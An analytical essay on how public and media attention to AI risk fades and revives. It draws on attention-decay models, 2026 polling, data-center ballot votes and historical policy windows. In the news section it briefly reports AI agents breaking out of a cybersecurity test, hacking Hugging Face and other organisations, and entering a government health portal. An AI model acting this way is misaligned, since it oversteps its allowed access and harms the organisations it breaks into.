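Attention to a single event usually fades in two phases, steeply at first and then gently. In 2019, Cristian Candia and colleagues modeled total attention as the sum of two kinds of memory. One is people's talk about something new, which dies away quickly. The other is the records some of that talk leaves, such as articles and citations, which people consult for much longer. Candia and colleagues fitted the model to scientific papers, patents, songs, films and athletes' biographies, for which the first phase lasts years.

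News events fade much faster. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, followed daily views of English Wikipedia articles about 8,921 earthquakes, deaths of well-known people, air accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. They kept the idea of two phases but changed the formula for the second:

S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

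S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak. The first term represents readers with a passing interest, and the second those whose interest lasts. At the typical values of about 0.4 for β and 0.3 for α, passing interest falls by a third every day, while lasting interest falls by about a fifth each time the number of days doubles. In all five categories, lasting interest typically overtook passing interest 10 or 11 days after the peak.

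For a worked example, take C₁ as 100,000 views and C₂ as 3,000, which makes the two groups equal between days 10 and 11.

| Days after the peak | Passing interest | Lasting interest | Total views | Share of day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67,000 | 3,000 | 70,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 13,500 | 1,900 | 15,400 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 3,300 | 5% |
| 30 | almost none | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1.5% |
| 100 | almost none | 750 | 750 | 1.1% |

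Most of the loss of attention comes in the first ten days, and very little changes between day 30 and day 100, so a campaigner who needs the public's full attention has about a week.

The model suits sudden events best. Igarashi and colleagues excluded any event whose views peaked five or more days after it happened, so their figures provide little evidence about stories that grow as journalists uncover more. Most of their events were also deaths of well-known people, which rarely lead to further deaths, whereas AI incidents can prompt investigations that uncover more incidents.

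### AI in the news before the summer of 2026

AI coverage increased sharply in 2023. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* describes stories arriving in bursts after companies announce a model or researchers publish a study. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, told the outlet that reporters rarely check later whether the product worked. Felix Simon, who studies AI and journalism at Oxford, calls the pattern a hype cycle, in which coverage starts with wild expectations, splits into utopian and dystopian stories, and cools as more careful reporting appears months later.

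Talk of AI catastrophe rose and then fell. According to Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a recap hostile to AI safety campaigners, "AI panic" peaked and then fell during 2024. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described the open letters and draft bills of a few years earlier and said people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. The Iran war, which was in the news that month, can't explain a decline that had begun two years before.

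These are observers' impressions, not counts. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) provides a longer record, measuring the yearly share of articles about AI risk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s archive. The share was low before 2016, and the subject has remained part of the newspaper's coverage since then. Investors read the *Journal* partly to learn about threats to their money, so its coverage of AI risk may be steadier than the general public's interest. Yearly figures also hide bursts of coverage that last only a few weeks.

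### After the Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists Anthropic's report on July 30 that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta's on August 5 that one of its models had hacked a company. The next entry is Google's, 44 days later, on September 18.

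The break-in stayed in the news throughout that gap. A PBS interview programme discussed it on September 3 in *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). On September 16, International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reported that researchers had found warning signs from two months before the attack. As late as October 25, Higgins's *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) criticised the panic of the first reactions. These later stories show that somebody still thought the subject worth covering, but not how many people were reading.

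Interest in human extinction surged before Google's disclosure. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, had given similar odds for years. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning spread when many earlier ones had not. One plausible reason is that the summer's break-ins had given people something concrete to picture. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave business reporters a reason to cover the argument.

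AI executives also called for a slowdown that month. On September 24, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal. OpenAI said the next day that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways, and on September 28 it delayed a new model over safety concerns.

As a rough estimate, the summer peak lasted just under four weeks, from July 21 to about August 15, if every disclosure set off a ten-day burst of attention like those on Wikipedia. The autumn peak began around September 9 and lasted at least until about October 8. Bursts from events this close together merge, because attention is still at about 15% of its day-one level six days after an event. The executives' calls, Coxon's resignation and the disclosures all fell within three weeks, so we can't separate their effects.

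Daily counts of articles and searches would improve on this estimate, but search data can mislead. A LessWrong post, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, reports that Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on June 5, 2025, stayed high through August 1 and dropped back the next day. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation that opened on June 6, but that would not explain why searches fell overnight eight weeks later. Real interest usually tapers off, so the sudden start and stop look more like the result of automated searches or a change in how Google counted.

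### One cycle or a series of peaks?

Attention to AI risk had already risen and fallen at least once before the surge of September 2026, so it has not followed a single smooth curve. This is consistent with Downs's account, whose final stage allows for occasional revivals. An alternative is that new events drive each peak. The two accounts differ mainly in what they predict for quiet weeks and for the size of later bursts.

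If the public is tiring of AI risk, coverage in weeks without an incident should fall towards its old level, and each equally serious incident should attract less attention than the last. If events drive attention, later bursts should be about as big as earlier ones, and coverage between them should rise as incidents become more frequent. In the worked example, one event leaves about 1.3% of its day-one attention after seven weeks. Three equal events on the dates of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosures would together have left about 4% of one event's day-one attention by September 8, if their audiences did not overlap. The rise is small, but researchers could detect it by counting articles about AI safety separately from those about AI companies' share prices.

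A recession would make it harder to tell whether people had lost interest in AI risk, because an AI incident would get less coverage even if they hadn't. Researchers could compare AI coverage with coverage of an unrelated danger such as terrorism. If both shrank by a similar proportion, the recession would be the more likely cause, but if only AI coverage shrank, editors or readers had probably lost interest.

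## Polls on AI during the war, price rises and election of 2026

Americans' concern about AI did not fall in 2026, even though a war, high prices and a midterm election competed for attention. Pew and Quinnipiac had both asked about AI before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and they found at least as much concern when they repeated their questions during the war. This was a mild test, though, because hardly anyone that year named unemployment as the country's main problem. In November, voters in dozens of towns rejected data centers by large margins, but very few people told pollsters that AI had decided their vote for Congress.

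### Three years without a decline

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) reported that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The figure rose to 52% in 2023, as chatbots such as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew did the latest survey in late June 2026, almost four months into the war.

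This is weak evidence against Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which people lose interest once they learn what they would have to give up to solve a problem. But few Americans have yet had to give up anything for AI safety, so that stage may not have arrived.

The steady national figure hides large changes among age groups.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
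| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 points, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12. In the older group, 72% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, slightly more than in 2024, so they had not been reassured about work. They may have got used to AI. Concern can fade in one large group without changing the national average if it rises in another.

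### Fear of extinction has moved more

Worry about catastrophe has been less steady. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that earlier questions had mentioned "profound risks", which might have frightened people. YouGov repeated the question with a new sample of 1,000, moving or removing the alarming questions, and got 46% again.

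By March 2025 the figure was 37%, according to YouGov (2025), and by the end of June it was back up to 43%. The 2023 and 2025 polls had margins of error of about 3 and 4 points, so the nine-point fall is probably real. The later six-point rise is only just larger than chance alone could produce.

Pew's measure of general concern hardly moved over the same two years. Fear of extinction therefore seems to fade more easily than general concern, and some of it faded without a recession or a war. The starting figure of 46%, from April 2023, may have been partly a reaction to a public letter calling for a pause in AI development, which more than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed.

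Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 does not continue this series, because its "could potentially" wording is easier to agree with than YouGov's.

Naming AI in a question also seems to increase the share of people who say they are concerned. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction from any cause and 46% about extinction caused by AI, though the first group should include everyone in the second. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* found the same inconsistency about jobs, with 56% concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year but only 52% concerned about losing a job for any reason. Among the other threats on YouGov's list, two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, just over half about climate change, and 25% about an alien invasion.

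People on forums have repeated the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%, citing a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies public attitudes to AI. A fall of 31 points would be more than three times as large as any in the YouGov series. Asking a different question could produce it without anyone changing their mind. In September, Quinnipiac University got 73% from one question about the threat from AI and 33% from another in the same poll. The 67% and 36% are evidence of a decline only if they come from the same question, put to similar samples at two different times.

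### What the war displaced

The war quickly changed what Americans called the most important issue. Napolitan News Service regularly asks 2,000 registered voters to name that issue in their own words. In the first week of March, 15% mentioned foreign policy and 14% Iran, while the economy fell six points in a week and lost its usual first place. War and foreign policy still led in a poll published on April 20, with a combined 31%. A few days later the economy led again, by 29% to 25%, and in a poll published on May 25 it led by 33% to 24%.

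The economy was thus displaced only briefly, and partly because of how Napolitan grouped the answers. In early March, 25% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats named the economy, more than the share of all voters who named Iran or the share who named foreign policy. Voters also remained concerned about the war after late April. About a quarter still named it in May, and in late October Saad listed it with the economy and health care as the leading priorities for the midterms.

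Gallup's monthly question gives a baseline from just before the war, as its February interviews ran from February 2 to 16 (FOX 13 News, *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*).

| 2026 | Any economic problem | War in the Middle East | Computers/technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 28% | 1% | under 1% |
| February | 25% | under 1% | under 1% |
| March | 32% | 5% | under 1% |
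| April | 32% | 8% | 1% |
| May | 37% | 5% | under 1% |
| June | 36% | 4% | under 1% |
| July | 28% | 3% | under 1% |
| August | 38% | 5% | 1% |
| September | 31% | 7% | 1% |

Mentions of the economy rose in Gallup's polls in March but fell in Napolitan's. Gallup accepts several answers from each person, so someone who names the war can also name prices, which may explain some of the difference. This suggests that a war pushes other problems aside most when people can name only one.

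Technology, the category closest to AI, never rose above 1%, so the war could have lowered it only slightly. The table also shows no lasting gain from the AI break-ins of July and August.

### Concern before and during the war

Direct questions about AI are more useful here, because the answers had room to fall. None did.

| Question | Before the war | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
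| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Technology could make my own job obsolete (Gallup, workers only) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

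The March figures matter most because Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) released them on March 30, when voters were naming the war more often than the economy. If the finite pool of worry hypothesis is right, worry about AI should have been at its lowest then, but it was well above the previous year's level on all three questions.

However, Quinnipiac's two readings are nearly a year apart, and concern about AI was already growing before the war. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. The war could therefore have reduced concern even though Quinnipiac's figure rose. For example, if the figure would have risen from 44% to 60% by March 2026 without the war, then the war lowered it by five points. To measure the war's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in mid-February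 and again in mid-March, preferably of the same people.

Two polls with similar questions suggest that opinion on the pace of AI was about the same in October as before the war. In late January, five weeks before the war, Blue Rose Research found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, 26% thought the pace was right, 2% thought it was too slow and 15% were unsure. In October, AP-NORC found 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was unsure, so the fair comparison leaves out Blue Rose's 15%, which raises its "too fast" share to 67% (57 ÷ 85). The two pollsters used different samples and slightly different wording, so they could have missed a change of several points either way.

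Answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life also barely changed between March and September, despite the summer's AI break-ins. An AI hacking a software company does not affect most people's daily lives, so the question may be a poor measure of the fears that matter most to AI safety campaigners. It is reassuring that the answers did not fall during the war, but answers that barely change after AI news might not change much after other events either.

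There is no poll from after the war that is free of its influence either, since the war was still a leading issue when the midterm campaign ended. All these polls came before November 5, when the shares of AI companies fell sharply, so they don't show how people respond to a financial shock. They are also all American, and people in a country that was not fighting might have reacted differently.

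### High prices, few layoffs

High prices affected Americans for longer than the war did. Inflation has been their top issue for four years, and the share naming it reached a new high in early October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). AP-NORC recorded its 64% in the same weeks, and Quinnipiac had just found that expectations of harm from AI in daily life had barely changed since March. Concern about AI can evidently stay high while prices are high.

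There was no mass unemployment during this period. Between March and September, only 1% to 3% of Gallup's respondents named unemployment or jobs as the country's main problem, while 10% to 16% named the cost of living. Like the climate polls taken after 2021, the 2026 polls are therefore better evidence of how public concern responds to inflation than of how it responds to a recession.

Workers' fear that AI will take their own job began rising only recently. YouGov found it flat for two years, at 34% or 35% in every poll from July 2023 to June 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of employed people very or somewhat concerned that AI could make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. Of the public's worries about AI, a recession would be most likely to strengthen this one. It has grown while voters complained most about prices, and Blue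 Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, argues that people experience job fears and high prices as a single threat from a system rigged for the wealthy.

### Support for rules, and where AI ranks

Large majorities still want government to act. In September, 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents said it was important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. On the pace of development, 47% wanted to slow down and another 30% wanted a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In AP-NORC's October poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with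 China.

Opponents' arguments may not shift these numbers much, at least in a survey. In 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three descriptions of a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with a plain description, 61% when the description quoted technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included critics' warnings about lost economic and social benefits. Reading one sentence of criticism is very different from living through a recession in which politicians blame AI rules for layoffs. But the result suggests that being unaware of the costs was not the only reason people supported a pause.

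There are early signs of a party divide. Fortune reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown, and 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Both parties still agree on the need for human control, whereas they were divided on climate policy by 2010. Party leaders could build on the gap of about 25 points over the pace of development if they decide to fight over an AI bill.

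AI is rising among voters' priorities but still ranks low, so it may still have little weight in an election. Blue Rose Research placed it 29th of 39 issues early in 2026 but noted that its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the year.

### The local votes on data centers

On November 3, people in ten states voted on local measures to allow or restrict data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Data centers take up land and use a great deal of electricity. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 such measures, of which the side favouring restriction won 46. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, used a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia, in which opponents of development won 40 of 41, passing 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 proposals that would have helped developers.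 Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the election, also counted 41 measures but reported two exceptions rather than one.

Lundry and Mills disagree about which measures to include, but both found that opponents won all 13 votes on proposals to let data centers in and lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Lundry calculates that the side favoring restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's decision to rezone farmland for the project, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

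These towns don't represent the whole country. Ohio alone had 21 of the 47 measures, and a measure usually gets onto a local ballot because residents are already angry. But national polls also found majority opposition. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. CBS found that 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were opposed.

Opposition to data centers was stronger when they were closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Ballot measures also won more support when they were specifically about data centers. Advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all averaged 81% for restriction, and votes on specific projects averaged 79%. Five measures that set general procedures and never mentioned data centers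 averaged 51%. One of these, in Harwood, would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects, and about 75% of voters rejected it.

That should worry campaigners, because many AI safety proposals also set procedures, such as outside testing and incident reporting. Five local votes can't show how people would respond to a federal testing law, and the 86% support for independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll is evidence against this worry. But Quinnipiac's question mentioned AI companies, while Harwood's ballot did not mention data centers.

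### How many votes AI decided

Whether AI also decided votes for Congress depends on how the pollster asked.

| Poll | What people rated or chose | Share for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Whether it was a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% (23% crucial) |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether it was crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
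| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all | 33% yes |
| NBC poll before the election | The single most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, whole sample | The single most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |

NBC's 23% who said "crucial" is close to AP's one in four. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be separate confirmation because American networks have often shared one exit poll.

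NBC's 56% for AI is less impressive beside the figures for other issues in the same poll. Government corruption got 90%, the cost of living 89%, the Iran war 74% and immigration enforcement 73%. The five figures add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues a crucial or major factor. Because voters could name so many issues, a majority for one of them doesn't show that it changed their vote.

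TrueDot.ai's survey of 1,952 registered voters shows how much question wording affects the results. The firm asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all. In the first group, 57% reported any real influence, compared with 33% in the second, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Lundry says people asked "how much" will give an issue some credit, but many will say "not at all" when the pollster offers that answer first.

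OpenAI paid for the TrueDot.ai survey and would presumably prefer data centers to look unimportant. But NBC's pre-election poll also found 3%, and Cygnal, a Republican firm, found 1%, its founder Brent Buchanan told Newsweek. Mills says that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So voters who hardly considered AI when choosing a candidate were still happy for the winners to regulate it.

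The ballot measures and Cygnal's 1% are consistent because the local results measure policy support, while Cygnal's question measures salience. The local measures didn't require voters to rank data centers against grocery prices, so someone who cared a little about data centers and a lot about inflation could use the same ballot to vote on both.

Christian Britschgi of Reason nonetheless called it a data center election. He points out that 3% is far more than the issue would have had in 2024. He also notes that voters object to data centers mainly because of higher electricity prices, so some of the people who told pollsters that living costs came first may have been thinking of data centers too. Lundry disagrees mostly about the label, using the same evidence to call it an affordability election in which data centers were the part of the problem that people could see and vote against.

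Candidates' results don't settle whether campaigning against data centers won votes. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. But 2026 was a bad year for Republicans, and Democrats were winning with many different messages. Britschgi cites an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the subject no longer set the parties apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been the most willing to try the message.

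### Opposition to data centers is mostly not fear of AI

People who vote against a data center may have no opinion on whether humans will lose control of AI. When TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them most about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said strain on the power grid, 15% said harms from AI itself and 13% said water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. Voters also resented not having a say. 28% told TrueDot.ai that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers themselves.

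Some of the hostility does come from unease about AI. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the Newsweek event that broader anxiety about AI shaped how people saw the facilities. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry less about any one thing AI had done than about a world they felt was slipping out of their control.

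This opposition will probably last as long as electricity is expensive, and another rise in prices would strengthen it. A recession with heavy job losses could weaken it, because a town with high unemployment may want the construction work and tax revenue that a developer promises. Mamo warned against treating the votes as a national mandate, since some parts of the country are looking for economic development.

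## Case histories: laws passed or lost as attention moved

A law can outlast the public interest that produced it, so if Congress passed AI safety rules while the subject was prominent, they might survive a recession that drove AI out of the headlines. American environmental law is the most encouraging precedent. Congress passed the main statutes shortly before the 1973 oil crisis and kept them afterwards, although it postponed some of their deadlines. During the 2008 financial crisis, a climate bill passed in Britain and another failed in the United States. In 2025, governments backed away from AI safety even though there was no economic crisis.

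### Policy windows

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon described policy windows, short periods in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. He called these three elements streams and argued that they mostly run separately. Officials notice problems, specialists work out solutions (often years before anyone asks for them), and the political mood changes with elections and campaigns. During a window, someone with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, can push it through.

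Policy windows often close unused because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention tends to lurch to another problem before policymakers can work out a solution from scratch. Anyone who starts drafting an AI bill after a disaster will therefore probably finish too late. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, note that the windows in Kingdon's examples typically stayed open for only a few months.

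Kingdon's idea of policy windows is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Once a law has passed, researchers can nearly always find a window it passed through, while missed windows leave less evidence. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 studies from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same terms to mean different things. The cases in this section were also chosen in hindsight. They are well-known episodes, mostly American and British, and not a systematic sample, so they can show how a shock delays or stops a law but not how often it does.

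| Law or policy | Public interest peaked | Shock | Decisive dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental laws | April 1970 | Oil embargo, October 1973 | Clean Air Act, December 1970; Clean Water Act, October 1972 |
| UK Climate Change Act | 2006–07 | Financial crisis, September 2008 | Became law, November 2008 |
| US climate bill (Waxman-Markey) | 2007 | Financial crisis, September 2008 | Passed the House, June 2009; abandoned in the Senate, July 2010 |
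| US bank regulation (Dodd-Frank) | After September 2008 | The same crisis | Became law, July 2010 |
| US pandemic preparedness | 2020 | COVID-19 itself | $65 billion plan, September 2021, never funded |

### Environmental law before the oil crisis

In 1965, 17% of Americans picked air and water pollution as one of the three national problems that most needed the government's attention. In late April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53% did, according to Resources.

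Congress and President Richard Nixon acted during that surge (dates from Lewis 1985, *The Birth of EPA*). On January 1, 1970, Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. About 20 million people took part in Earth Day on April 22. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened on December 2, and at the end of that month Nixon signed the Clean Air Act, which required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% by 1975 or 1976.

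The environmental laws passed even though American troops were fighting in Vietnam and the economy was in recession. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in December 1969 to 6.1% a year later, though the recession was mild compared with 2008. Both parties wanted credit for the laws, since Nixon expected to face the Senate's leading environmentalist, the Democrat Edmund Muskie, in the next presidential election. The government could also build on existing programs. EPA took over a federal water program that dated from 1948 and an air program that dated from 1955, along with thousands of staff.

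The Clean Water Act took longer, and by the time it passed, far fewer people named pollution as one of the country's biggest problems. Simon's *The Bipartisan Beginnings of the Clean Water Act* reports that House and Senate negotiators spent ten months and forty meetings reconciling their versions. Nixon vetoed the result in October 1972 because it would cost $24 billion when prices and taxes were already rising. Within hours the Senate overrode him by 52 to 12, and the House followed by 247 to 23. Across the two chambers, 113 Republicans voted against their own president. Legislators can evidently finish an expensive bill after public interest has peaked if both parties want it.

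### What the oil shock delayed

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States because it had supported Israel in a war that month. The embargo lasted until March 1974, and unemployment reached 9% in the recession that followed. The embargo gave opponents of the Clean Air Act a new argument. Environmental Law Reporter (1974), a legal journal, described critics who said Congress had passed the act assuming that fuel would never run short.

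Environmentalists' clearest defeat was over the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, which they had held up in court since 1970. In July 1973 the Senate split evenly on whether to bar further court challenges, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favor of the bar. Resources for the Future's *Environmental trade offs and other choices* (1974) reports that the pipeline bill's prospects were uncertain that fall until the public recognized that the energy crisis would be long and severe. Congress passed the bill in mid-November. But the Senate vote came three months before the oil embargo, so worry about energy supplies was already weakening the environmentalists' position.

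The same Congress passed the Endangered Species Act that year, as ProQuest's *93rd Congress* notes, and Nixon signed it in late December, during the embargo. The law did not seem to threaten gasoline supplies.

Congress weakened the air pollution rules less than their critics wanted. Its Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974 let EPA suspend limits for plants that could not get clean fuel, but only until June 30, 1975. Plants that switched from oil or gas to coal could get until January 1, 1979 to comply. Environmental Law Reporter's *Coal Conversion and Air Pollution* explains that the law postponed the deadline for car emissions but kept the final standards. On May 1, 1974, the day the House passed its version by 349 to 43, it rejected a proposal to suspend car controls until 1977 except in heavily polluted areas. The vote was 169 to 221, according to the League of Conservation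 Voters' *1974 Scorecard Vote* (1974).

Carmakers then won more time. The figures in EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) make it possible to measure the delay.

| Pollutant | Typical new car, early 1950s (grams per mile) | Limit under the 1970 law | Original deadline | When new cars met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 13 | 0.41 | 1975 | By 1981 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
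| Nitrogen oxides | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 in 1981; 0.4 phased in from 1994 |

Carbon monoxide from a new car thus fell by 96%, but six years late, and the original limit for nitrogen oxides took effect about 18 years late. The oil shock caused only part of the delay. Before the embargo, William Ruckelshaus, EPA's first head, had already given carmakers an extra year, a compromise that outraged both sides, according to Time magazine. Congress postponed the standards again in 1977, three years after the embargo ended, because carmakers asked it to.

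Public worry about pollution grew during these years. In Harris polls, the share calling air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40% to 67%, according to Resources. But in a 1977 poll, 48% would accept weaker air pollution laws to produce more coal, and 41% would not. Congress's decision to keep the rules and move the dates was close to what voters seem to have wanted.

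The energy crisis also led Congress to pass the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which set the first fuel economy standards for cars. Environmentalists could welcome the standards, though Congress justified them by the need to use less oil.

### Two climate bills in the financial crisis

Britain's Climate Change Act became law on November 26, 2008, ten weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. It committed the government to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% from their 1990 level by 2050, with a legal limit for each five-year period until then, and it created an independent Climate Change Committee to advise ministers. Only a few members of Parliament voted against it. Ministers had raised the target from 60% to 80% that October, while they were rescuing the banks.

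Carter and Jacobs date the British climate policy window from 2006 to at least 2010, far longer than Kingdon's theory would predict. In March 2006 the government's plans would have cut emissions by an extra 2 or 3 million tonnes a year. By July 2009, in the middle of the recession, it planned to cut more than 9 million tonnes a year. Carter and Jacobs attribute the long window partly to a "competitive consensus", in which the main parties tried to outbid each other on climate change. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to change his party's image.

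Timing also helped the British act. The government introduced the bill in November 2007, so Parliament had done most of the work before the banks collapsed, and unemployment was still only about 6% when the bill passed.

The American bill, sponsored by the Democratic representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, would have capped emissions and made companies hold tradable permits for them. The House passed it by 219 to 212 on June 26, 2009, with only eight Republicans in favor. On July 22, 2010, the Democrats' Senate leader, Harry Reid, gave up on a climate bill because he lacked the votes.

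The recession certainly hurt the climate bill. Unemployment was 9.5% when the House voted, and by March 2010 Gallup (2010) found Americans less worried about a range of environmental problems than at any time in 20 years. But the Senate's rules mattered at least as much. Sixty of the 100 senators must agree to end debate on most bills, while a British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass its bills. Democrats and their allies held 60 seats for only a few months in 2009 and early 2010, and they used them for health care reform. From February 2010 they held 59. If a simple majority had been enough, they could have lost nine of those votes and still passed a climate bill with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

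Cost was another difference. The British act set targets without charging anyone, and a European trading scheme already covered power stations and heavy industry. Waxman-Markey would have raised energy prices directly. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the average net cost at about $175 per household in 2020. Opponents called the bill an energy tax, which sounded worse during mass layoffs than it would have in 2007.

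The BP oil spill of April 2010 raised public concern but did not save the American climate bill. The bill's Senate sponsors had offered more offshore drilling to attract Republicans, and the spill made that offer hard to defend. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican negotiating with them, withdrew the same month.

### The British consensus breaks

Matthew Lockwood, an energy policy researcher at the University of Sussex, argued in *The political sustainability of climate policy* (2013) that the British act locked in emissions cuts legally but not politically. In a July 2008 survey, a third of Conservative members of Parliament were not convinced that humans were changing the climate. In January 2010, 141 of the party's candidates ranked cutting Britain's carbon footprint last of 19 priorities.

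Lockwood looked too pessimistic for a decade, until the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the act. Reform UK, a populist party to the right of the Conservatives, had already said it would scrap the act's target of net-zero emissions. Together the two parties had 48% support in the polls, Lockwood wrote in the University of Sussex's *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (2025). He argued that the act had survived because the parties agreed on it, and that others were wrong to think the act had created that agreement. Voters also had little to defend, because most had not yet seen lower electricity bills or new jobs they could trace to the act.

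The act survived the financial crisis, years of slow growth and Brexit. The main threat to it is a change in party politics, which fits the American polling evidence that party conflict did more lasting damage to climate concern than unemployment did.

### When the crisis is the problem

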